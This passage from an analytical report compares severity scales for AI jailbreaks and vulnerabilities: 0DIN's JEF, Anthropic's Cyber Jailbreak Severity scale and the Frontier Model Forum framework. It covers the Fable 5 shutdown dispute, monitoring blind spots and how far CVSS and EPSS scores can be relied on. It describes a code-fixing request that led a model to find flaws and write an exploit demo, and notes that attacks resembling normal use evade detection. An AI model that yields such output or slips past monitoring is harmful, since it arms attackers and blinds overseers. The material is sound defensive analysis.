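- "Vendors" is the share of the AI companies tested whose models the technique breaks. 0DIN caps the number of companies at 5.
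- "Models" is the share of individual models it breaks, capped at 31.
- "Retargetability" is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works, or 0 if nobody can adapt it to a new subject.
- "Fidelity" is the average quality of the answers, including how detailed and correct they are.

In 0DIN's example, a technique works against models from 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models overall, on 2 of 3 subjects, and the answers average 80% for quality. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24), or 6.95.

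0DIN has five standard tests. Four check for details that real instructions for making certain drugs or weapons would contain, and the fifth measures how much of the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book the model reproduces. An answer must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty, or 80% on the book test. When 0DIN counts subjects for retargetability, it gives copyrighted text the same weight as anthrax, so the resulting score is a poor measure of how much harm a technique could do.

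The formula also has no input for effort or detection. Suppose Finding B works on one model from one vendor, only for cyber attacks, and its answers average 90% for quality. (0DIN would need an extra test to measure this, because none of the five covers hacking.) The score would be

10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 3.2

The technique would score 9.7 if it broke every model and worked on every subject with the same quality. But the narrow version would still score 3.2 if it had taken ten minutes to find instead of 40 hours, or had triggered no flags instead of 300.

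Reach is somewhat related to cost, because a technique that works on many models and subjects can be used more often, which spreads its discovery cost over more successes. This makes JEF a reasonable way to rank techniques for a bounty programme that covers many companies. However, an operator can't use it to estimate how soon other attackers are likely to find a technique, or whether anyone would notice them using it.

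0DIN makes one allowance for easy targets by requiring a technique to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R, which it considers too prone to breaking their own rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a jailbreak rating that goes further by including both ease of discovery and ease of deployment, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

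### Effort, access, knowledge and detection compared

The table shows what a grader has to assess under each system.

| System | Effort | Access | Knowledge | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's AIVSS | Partly, through obstacles in the CVSS base score and whether an exploit exists; no hours, money or success rate | Yes, through the attacker's position and privileges in CVSS | No; CVSS assumes an attacker who knows the target | Slightly, through opacity; possibly also through mitigation |
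| Microsoft's classification | Whether the victim must act; ease of exploitation, without a scale | No separate grade | No | No |
| 0DIN's JEF | No, apart from excluding techniques that work only on the easiest models | No | No | No |

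## Rating the severity of jailbreaks

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's newest models off the market for more than two weeks. The US government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor. No existing scale could resolve the disagreement. Microsoft's tables assign no severity to jailbreaks, and 0DIN's formula has no input for what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic published a draft scale within weeks, and the Frontier Model Forum released its own in November.

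### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous requests.

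Amazon researchers found a way past those filters, and Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

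The technique was simple and, according to Kahn (2026), amounted to asking Fable 5 to fix some code. The model then identified vulnerabilities in the code and, in one case, wrote a demonstration of how to exploit one.

The government was concerned that advanced hacking capabilities would reach people who shouldn't have them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. New Kerala (2026) quotes Sacks as finding it "difficult to fathom" how the company could call a jailbreak of a "cyber weapon" not serious. But Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* ties the export limits partly to China, so they are a poor guide to how severe the government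 thought the jailbreak was.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration.

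Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in this conclusion, since its newest products were off the market. The conclusion had some outside support. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said they showed capabilities that defenders need. However, Anthropic had given her the findings. According to Kahn, she found the technique easy to use but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

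The comparison is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If code has only simple flaws, a model asked to fix it can find only simple flaws. To learn whether the same request could get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can, a tester would have to use code that contains such flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but it doesn't describe such a test.

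Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work as a result.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic sorted jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that the filters block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

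In early July, Anthropic published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which also accounts for how easily attackers can get and use a technique. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Maximum | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
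|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | 2 | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | The model does most of the work, on the first or second try | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
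| Discoverability | 2 | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The maximum values of 2 come from press reports. They are consistent with Mitchell (2026), *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, which describes three levels of discoverability. The middle level covers techniques that standard testing would find.

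The grader adds the four scores, for a total of up to 10, and converts the total to a level. If the capability gain score is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with other open findings.

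Finding B, the invented universal jailbreak for cyber attacks, took 40 expert hours and $2,000 to find and then works 80% of the time. Suppose the model is an agent that can carry out expert-level attacks no other available tool can. Capability gain is then 4 and breadth is 2. Ease of weaponization is also 2, because anyone can paste in the finished prompt and has a 96% chance of success within two tries, if the tries are independent. Forty hours is well short of months, so discoverability is probably 1:

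4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9

The total rises to 10 if somebody posts the technique online and drops to 8 if only a trusted reporter knows it. If the four levels above zero divide the ten points about evenly, all three totals would be rated critical. If a jailbreak gets full marks for capability gain and breadth, attacker effort can lower its total only to 6, which would be rated high under the same assumption.

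The gate creates a much larger jump at the other end. A jailbreak that is public, effortless and very broad gets CJS-0 if other models can do everything it unlocks. If a grader decides that it helps slightly more than those models do, its capability gain rises to 1 and its total to 7. That is more than the 4 points for a jailbreak that gives expert-level capability but is narrow, laborious and secret. A grader has discretion to raise the second jailbreak's level, but nobody can lower the first one's. The difference between no gain and a slight gain therefore needs careful measurement, and it was the point in dispute in June.

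Anthropic's evidence would put Amazon's finding at CJS-0, even though it was easy to use and widely reported. If it were the unlocked cyber weapon Sacks described, its capability gain would be close to 4. With a shared scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed only about capability gain. But they would still have needed someone to test the technique on harder targets and compare the results with those from other models.

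The definitions of full marks and zero for discoverability also need work, because they overlap. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes to find and a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, it qualifies for both full marks, because it is effectively public, and zero, because it is confidential. Full marks would be the safer choice, since others could find the jailbreak just as quickly.

Ease of weaponization has a similar problem. Anthropic defines it as the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack, but also says it concerns expertise with language models, while capability gain concerns expertise in hacking. If Finding B worked on a chatbot instead of an agent, its buyer might need hacking skill but no skill with models, so one grader could give it 2 and another 0. Graders need a rule for which axis counts the remaining hacking work.

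### Log4Shell at different dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In each of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model does essentially the same thing, which is to find the flaw. In the examples set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find it, so the jailbreak is more severe. In the present-day example, every scanner detects the flaw, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

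The scale needs its rule about raising the level because a narrow jailbreak can be dangerous and still score low. If the 2021 jailbreak found Log4Shell and nothing else, it would score 0 for breadth. Even with 4 for capability gain and 2 for ease of weaponization, it would total only 6 if the technique were confidential. Yet one unknown flaw in widely used software can do enormous damage, and Anthropic gives that situation as a reason to raise the level.

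The present-day grade of zero means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers already have. Log4Shell is still dangerous on any unpatched system. Grading this way directs a developer's effort sensibly, because blocking the model's answer would not stop anyone with a scanner from finding the flaw. But a CJS level then needs a date and a record of the tools the grader used for comparison.

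Anthropic uses a similar baseline to decide what Fable 5's filters should block. The filters are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic considers it low-risk for Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that those models can also find. If those models improve, a request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk, and a jailbreak that gets the request answered becomes less severe.

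### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. Like Anthropic's scale, the framework covers only cyber attacks, so neither can rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

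A grader gives four scores from 0 to 3. The first two make up severity and the last two make up likelihood.

| Score | What earns 0 | What earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models or tools | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack, with no redesign |
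| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | A great deal of spending on queries, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The final rating, from low to critical, combines severity and likelihood, and capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on it. This probably means that a jailbreak offering a small gain can't reach the top rating just because it is easy, and one offering a large gain can't fall to the bottom just because it is hard. That would prevent the problem in Anthropic's sum, where a jailbreak offering only a slight gain can score 7 in total.

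Here too, a jailbreak rated zero can cause harm. In an example from Tom's Hardware, an attacker jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. The attacker gains little from the jailbreak, since black-market services already sell such attacks. The Forum leaves such cases to a platform's ordinary policies and to standard security ratings.

The capability scale uses a different baseline at each end. Graders compare the jailbroken model with outside tools to assign a 0, and with the same model without safeguards to assign a 3. A complete jailbreak of a weak model could qualify for both scores, because it removes every safeguard but gives an attacker nothing new. The 0 presumably takes priority, since the Forum treats gain over existing tools as the most important factor, but graders need an explicit rule.

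Finding B scores about equally well on both scales. This table uses the same assumptions as before. Finding B gets a 1 for ease of discovery in the Forum's framework because 40 expert hours is a real obstacle but $2,000 is not much to spend.

| | Anthropic's scale | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Breadth or scope | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Weaponization or deployment | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
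| Discoverability or discovery | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Total if somebody publishes the technique | 10 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Result if other available models can do the same | CJS-0 | Lowest rating |

The two scores for effort make up half the points in the Forum's framework and 40% in Anthropic's, although the Forum's limits based on capability gain reduce their influence there. The Forum's framework comes closer to measuring attacker cost directly because it considers money, access and equipment. A reporter's silence can by itself lower the score under Anthropic's rules, but under the Forum's, as press accounts describe them, Finding B would be rated just as hard for another attacker to discover whether or not its first discoverer kept quiet.

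Finding B would score lower for deployment under the Forum's framework if it worked only on a chatbot, because a score of 3 requires automation that a novice can use.

Neither scale distinguishes finely between amounts of attacker effort. AISI's ten-minute jailbreak, which used a publicly known weakness, would score 2 for discoverability on Anthropic's scale, and its seven-hour jailbreak would probably score 1. That one-point difference may not change the level.

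### No score for detection

Neither scale has an axis for whether the operator would notice the attack. Finding B's totals would be the same if the search for it had produced no flagged queries instead of 300. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposes four different axes for government use, none of which covers detection.

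There are good reasons to leave detection difficulty out of a shared severity scale. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and each company monitors its own service differently, so a single detection score would be wrong for most of them. Outsiders can't check a company's claim that it would have caught an attack. Publishing the score would also tell attackers which techniques the monitors miss. Detection can also come too late, because a model can write an exploit in one reply, and the attacker keeps it even if the company closes the account an hour later.

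But Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on detection. The 12 June statement says the company aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to use monitoring to quickly detect and shut down successful attacks. Partly for this purpose, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and it acknowledged that this policy hurt its relations with them. Anthropic argued that this strategy as a whole brought Fable's risk down to the level of models already in use. If monitoring contributes substantially to that reduction, a jailbreak that evades it is more dangerous than one that triggers it, but the CJS scale gives both the same score.

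For example, Amazon's finding involved a request to fix code, which is so ordinary for a programmer that a reviewer reading the logs would have trouble telling an attacker from a customer. It would be around level 4 on the earlier scale of detection difficulty, logged but indistinguishable from normal use. The new filter's extra false alarms on routine coding also suggest that the two are hard to distinguish. Neither scale would count this difficulty as a reason for concern.

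As with CVSS, the case for leaving detection difficulty out of a severity rating is weaker when the company rating the finding also runs the system and holds its logs. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists testing the company's monitoring as a separate aim, so Anthropic already has a way to collect evidence on how hard jailbreaks are to detect.

The objections apply most strongly to a published score that companies could use to lower their own grades, and much less to letting graders raise a grade because nobody noticed the attack. Anthropic's scale could allow this without a fifth axis by adding evasion of monitoring to its list of reasons to raise the level. A developer would then gain nothing by exaggerating how well it monitors its users, although it could still fail to mention an attack that its monitors missed.

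### Companies rating their own models

Both scales come from the companies whose models they rate. Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, described the Forum to a congressional subcommittee as an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Resilient Cyber argues that such a scale will face the same doubts about credibility as a scale run by software vendors for their own vulnerabilities would. It would prefer that an organisation with wider membership maintain the scale, such as OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI.

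The AI Frontiers article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, criticizes developers for disputing the severity of the jailbreaks researchers report, grading severity by criteria the researchers can't see, and deciding alone how long a fix should take. Publishing a severity scale would reveal the criteria, but developers would still assign the scores.

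The companies can reply that they know the most about their own models. A developer can compare a jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards, which an outside researcher normally can't. The companies' interests also conflict to some extent. Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak and belongs to both groups now writing the scales. But they all benefit if governments see low grades, so rivalry between them is a weak check on the grading.

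CNAS proposes that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and assess their severity. Testing across the industry is the most valuable part, because measuring capability gain depends on it and in June the only published comparison came from Anthropic. The government isn't a neutral judge either, because it was a party to the June dispute and had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Any assessor would be more credible if it published its comparisons and had no power to order a shutdown.

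### What the jailbroken model can reach

Resilient Cyber also criticises Anthropic's four criteria for ignoring where the model is used. Jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent with access to a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Microsoft similarly says an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than on the technique alone.

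This objection matters most when an attacker manipulates somebody else's agent, because the agent's permissions then limit the damage. It matters less when an attacker uses their own account to get help with hacking, because the victims are elsewhere and the attacker can choose whichever deployment of the model helps most. The CJS scale was a response to this second kind of misuse, for which one rating per technique works reasonably well.

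For the first kind, a company that deploys the model would have to adjust the rating for its own systems. Resilient Cyber doubts that many will, because most organisations never made the equivalent adjustments to CVSS scores. Companies might be more likely to use an SSVC-style question about what the agent can do without approval than another formula.

One of CNAS's axes, depth, falls between technique and deployment. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or for an agent working through a long task. Deeper jailbreaks can take more effort to develop. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but needed days to extend it to agents working over many steps. Neither industry scale scores depth separately, although a shallow jailbreak would probably score lower on capability gain or ease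 of use.

### The moving baseline

A baseline that changes with the available tools can lower grades even when the danger stays the same or grows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives a reason for allowing this: what counts as an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice. With a fixed baseline, developers would eventually treat routine security work as an emergency. Eight months earlier, the Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had called the choice of baseline an open question.

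It is harder to decide which existing tools to include in the comparison. *Redeploying Fable 5* includes other, weaker AI models, and Tom's Hardware mentions models with fewer safeguards as alternatives an attacker could use. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally good at hacking, and researchers find a jailbreak for each. If every company compares its own model with the other four, each jailbreak gets a zero because it offers no gain. Each grade would correctly describe the effect of repairing one model, but together the grades would justify repairing none, even though repairing all five would make the capability unavailable.

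This could easily happen, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of breaking the weakest of four leading models at tens of dollars. One developer's lax safeguards would then lower the severity of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. Graders could avoid this by counting only tools that will stay available whatever the developers do, such as public scanners and models whose weights anyone can download. They would count what a rival's hosted model does with its safeguards working, but not what it does after a jailbreak its developer could still fix.

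That rule might not have changed the result for Amazon's finding, because Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It would matter more for a jailbreak that unlocks something every leading developer tries to block.

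## Whether scores agree and predict attacks

Operators can use severity grades to compare findings only if different people would give the same finding roughly the same grade. Lowering a grade because an attack is expensive assumes that attackers use expensive attacks less often. Researchers have tested both assumptions on ordinary software flaws, with mixed results. For AI findings, there are a few studies of agreement but almost none of whether grades predict attacks.

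### Scorers who disagree with each other and with themselves

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four common software flaws under version 3.1. The study focused on three metrics that experienced scorers had called troublesome.

| Metric | Flaw | How scorers split |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All five flaws tested | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed |
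| User interaction | Malicious code planted in a web page, which runs when anyone visits | 58% said the flaw requires interaction |
| User interaction | A malicious link that the victim has to click | 76% said the flaw requires interaction |
| Attack vector | A flaw in the Chrome browser | About 70% network, 30% local |
| Attack vector | A flaw in a PDF reader | About 60% local, 40% network |

Agreement on scope was barely above zero, on a measure where 1 is perfect. One participant wrote that asking ten people about it gets you "10 coin tosses". Given such low agreement, it is not unusual that EchoLeak's two official scores differ partly over scope.

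The planted web page resembles Finding A, the invented email injection, when the assistant acts only after its user asks something. In both cases the victim does something ordinary without knowing that it matters. Under FIRST's guidance, visiting the page counts as user interaction, but about four in ten scorers didn't choose that answer. For Finding A, counting the user's request as interaction is enough to lower the CVSS 3.1 score from "high" to "medium".

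Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed level, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. These changes look like noise, since people who had learned something would probably have moved their ratings mostly in one direction.

These figures probably overstate everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues picked metrics and flaws they expected to cause trouble. But they left out attack complexity, the metric closest to attacker effort, because it depends too much on context. Participants complained 18 times that they lacked the context to judge complexity, compared with 3 to 9 times for each metric tested. Agreement on effort could therefore be worse. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Consulting the official documents helped, but about 30%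 of participants had never read them.

Organisations also differ in consistent ways. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that vendors tend to score flaws higher than the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) does, while research organisations often score them lower. Microsoft's higher score for EchoLeak fits this pattern. The pattern is some evidence that companies don't always play down their own flaws, although software vendors rarely risk having a product taken off the market, as Anthropic's was in June.

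### The same AI attacks under several systems

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) uses CVSS, OWASP's Risk Rating, SSVC and an older method called DREAD to score 56 published attacks on language models. Many of the factors hardly varied between attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56, and 53 had a proof of concept. Under OWASP's method, the ratings for ease of exploit and intrusion detection typically varied by only 8% to 9% around their average within each type of attack. Attack complexity varied more than the other CVSS factors. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing systems are inadequate for these attacks.

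The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Almost everyone reaches these models over a network, so the attack vector shouldn't be expected to distinguish the attacks. The total scores varied much more than the factors did, with eight prompt injections ranging from 5.9 to 9.3 under CVSS. The method may also have reduced the variation, because three language models rated every attack and the researchers averaged the ratings after checking the reasoning. One model gave two attacks identical ratings until a researcher asked for distinct ones. At least two of the published totals are also wrong. They are given as 7.2 ("high"), but the CVSS formula gives 5.8 ("medium") for the values listed.

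In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) used both CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's method to score 52 threats to systems built on language models. The same team rated the same scenarios, so the differences come mainly from the methods. The severity labels matched for 29 threats. OWASP's label was higher for 17 and lower for 6. Four of these 23 mismatches were two levels apart, such as "low" under CVSS and "high" under OWASP. Six threats were critical under OWASP and none under CVSS. Most of the jailbreaks received identical ratings within each method, so neither method distinguished a jailbreak that takes minutes from one that takes days.

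Scoring systems for ordinary software also disagree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared four systems on 600 Microsoft flaws in 2025, and only five flaws appeared in every system's top 100, according to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026). Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the systems measure different things, but an operator who changes systems will also change which findings come first.

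### Language models as graders

Operators increasingly want language models to grade reports because they arrive faster than people can read them. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 240 bug-bounty reports for which the vendor and the reporter had already agreed on a CVSS score. With the best prompt, a model chose the right severity level for just under 50% of the reports, compared with 39% for answering "medium" every time.

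Most errors were overestimates. Under every prompt, the models overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low severity. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to harm is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which reports rarely give. Reporters also tend to earn more for severe findings, so they describe what a flaw could lead to. The eight models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, but in a small follow-up, a more advanced model also inferred an account takeover that the report had never claimed.

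A 50% match is not obviously worse than human performance, since Wunder and colleagues' participants repeated their own severity level only 57% of the time, though that study used different, deliberately awkward flaws. The direction of the errors matters more. When people changed their ratings, the changes went up and down about equally, so averaging several people's ratings would cancel much of the noise. Averaging several models' ratings removes less, because the models share mistakes. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 31,000 flaws and found that they misjudged many of the same ones, so combining their answers helped only marginally.

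Models also make arithmetic mistakes. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model's CVSS score matched the one calculated from its own metric values only 3.4% of the time. Operators can easily calculate the score with software instead, but in this study that increased the average error from 1.58 points to 2.08, apparently because the metric values were less accurate than the model's overall guess.

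Grading a jailbreak starts with deciding whether it worked. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared two model graders, which agreed on 78% to 87% of responses in the main test. Much of that agreement could have come from chance. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement and reaches 1 when graders always agree, was between 0.33 and 0.59. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three model judges all recognised the four clear jailbreaks and disagreed mostly about different kinds of refusal. That is reassuring for the worst cases, although four is a small sample. Graders can also agree and all be wrong. FAR.AI's automated graders missed almost a quarter of the successes that people had identified.

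Human experts have trouble agreeing on how severe a harm is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 19% of the variation in single ratings of potential harm reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and error. Much of the disagreement came from the experts' different clinical principles, so clearer instructions might not remove it. The responses were not attacks, but the result suggests that graders may disagree about impact as much as about effort. There appears to be no published test in which several people grade the same jailbreak on Anthropic's scale or the Frontier Model Forum's.

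### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of known software flaws, but estimates of that share differ more than tenfold. The security company VulnCheck puts it near 1.4%, as Clubic reported in November 2026. Of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, CISA's catalogue listed about 0.3% as exploited within seven months of publication, based on counts in *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026). Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports signs of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws every month, or roughly 5% of those with a CVSS score. Empirical Security counts flaws of any age and uses many kinds of sensor, whereas CISA lists a flaw only after confirming that attackers are using it.

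A case-control study can test whether high scores identify the flaws that attackers exploit. It compares flaws that attackers have used (the cases) with similar flaws that they haven't (the controls). If the score is informative, high scores should be more common among the cases. Allodi and Massacci applied this design to CVSS-based repair policies in 2014.

Empirical Security's figures allow a rough version of this comparison, without matching similar flaws. About 75% of the flaws exploited over 30 days had a CVSS score of 7 or higher, but so did about half of the unexploited ones. An organisation that repaired everything scoring 7 or higher would fix about 1.5 times as many exploited flaws per repair as one that picked flaws at random, but only about 6% of the flaws it repaired would be ones that attackers used in those 30 days.

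The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and FIRST publishes the estimates daily. EPSS uses a machine-learning model trained on past exploitation to weight inputs including the flaw's age, its vendor, its CVSS metrics, mentions online and any public exploit code. It doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would do. Version 4 could cover roughly the same share of exploited flaws as the CVSS rule by selecting only 6% of all flaws, and attackers exploited 47% of the flaws it selected.

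EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect prediction 1. Version 3's published result of 0.779, from *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), isn't comparable because version 4 broadened what counts as exploitation. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, so tests by outsiders deserve more weight.

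Martinuz and Ceravolo ran such a test on version 4. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, took the top 5% under each system, and checked which flaws CISA listed as exploited over the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed as exploited | In the EPSS top 5% | In the CVSS top 5% | Expected from a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
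| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

The CVSS figures depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties. In the 2025 group, they filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list with the earliest published of the flaws that scored 9.8. Depending on which tied flaws they chose, the list could have included 3 to 9 exploited flaws, still well short of 16. For 2026 the range is 1 to 5, so that comparison doesn't favour either system. More than half of the exploited flaws in each group were on neither list. The test also left out flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30 (92 in the 2025 group), so it measures how well the scores predict slower exploitation.

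One flaw in the study, CVE-2025-68613, had a CVSS score of 9.9 a week after publication. By day 30, an NVD score of 8.8 had taken precedence, which dropped the flaw out of the top 5%. Over the same period, its EPSS probability rose from 3.5% to 64%. CISA listed it as exploited in March 2026.

These results count against using CVSS alone to decide what to repair first, but they don't show that it measures severity badly, because a flaw can be extremely harmful and still unattractive to attackers. The part of a score that records attacker effort is different, because it is meant to help estimate how often attacks will happen.

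### Why AI findings have no such record

EPSS can use data on past attacks because thousands of organisations run the same software, attacks on a given flaw tend to look alike, and each flaw has a CVE number that people can use to pool their observations. Jailbreaks usually lack all three. Few receive an identifier, so two companies may not realise they have seen the same technique. Attackers can reword a prompt every time. The evidence is mostly in the private logs of the company that runs the model, and an outside network sensor detects only an encrypted connection to a popular service.

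Lambros and Wilson (2026) probably made the closest attempt at a comparison in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They sorted 6,639 public records into 20 risk categories and compared the resulting ranking with a survey of about 29 practitioners. Weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth in the records, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth.

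The practitioners may still be right. About 95% of the records come from databases of software vulnerabilities, so most describe reported flaws, with no confirmation that anyone attacked them. Lambros and Wilson suggest that defences against prompt injection now stop many attempts before they become public incidents. Victims may also not notice successful injections, as EchoLeak's victims probably wouldn't have.

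Undetected attacks would bias any such record toward conspicuous techniques. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous techniques and 100 quiet ones, and attackers use 30 of each. If operators notice 80% of the conspicuous techniques in use and 10% of the quiet ones, the record will contain 24 conspicuous techniques and 3 quiet ones. A model trained on it would predict that attackers are eight times as likely to use a conspicuous technique as a quiet one, and would rank the attacks that operators most often miss as low priority. Dividing each count by its detection rate would correct this, but the rate for quiet attacks is the hardest to measure. If an analyst put it at 5% when it was 10%, the estimated number of quiet techniques in use would double from 30 to 60.

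Fixing a flaw before attackers use it can also make an accurate severity score look wrong. In a study of whether scores predict attacks, EchoLeak would count as a high-scoring flaw with no known exploitation, even though Microsoft's fix may be the reason. This problem affects hosted AI services more than ordinary software because one company can fix the flaw for every user at once.

### Adding and multiplying ranks

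The doubts about FMEA's product and AIVSS's sum apply to any score built by adding or multiplying ranks. Spring and colleagues argue in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021) that these operations have no defined meaning for ranked categories. Suppose one finding is rated high on one factor and low on another, while a second finding is rated medium on both. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, both findings total 4. If they count as 1, 2 and 4, the first finding scores higher, 5 to 4. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, the second scores higher, 6 to 5. All three sets of numbers keep the categories in order, so the order alone can't determine which finding is worse.

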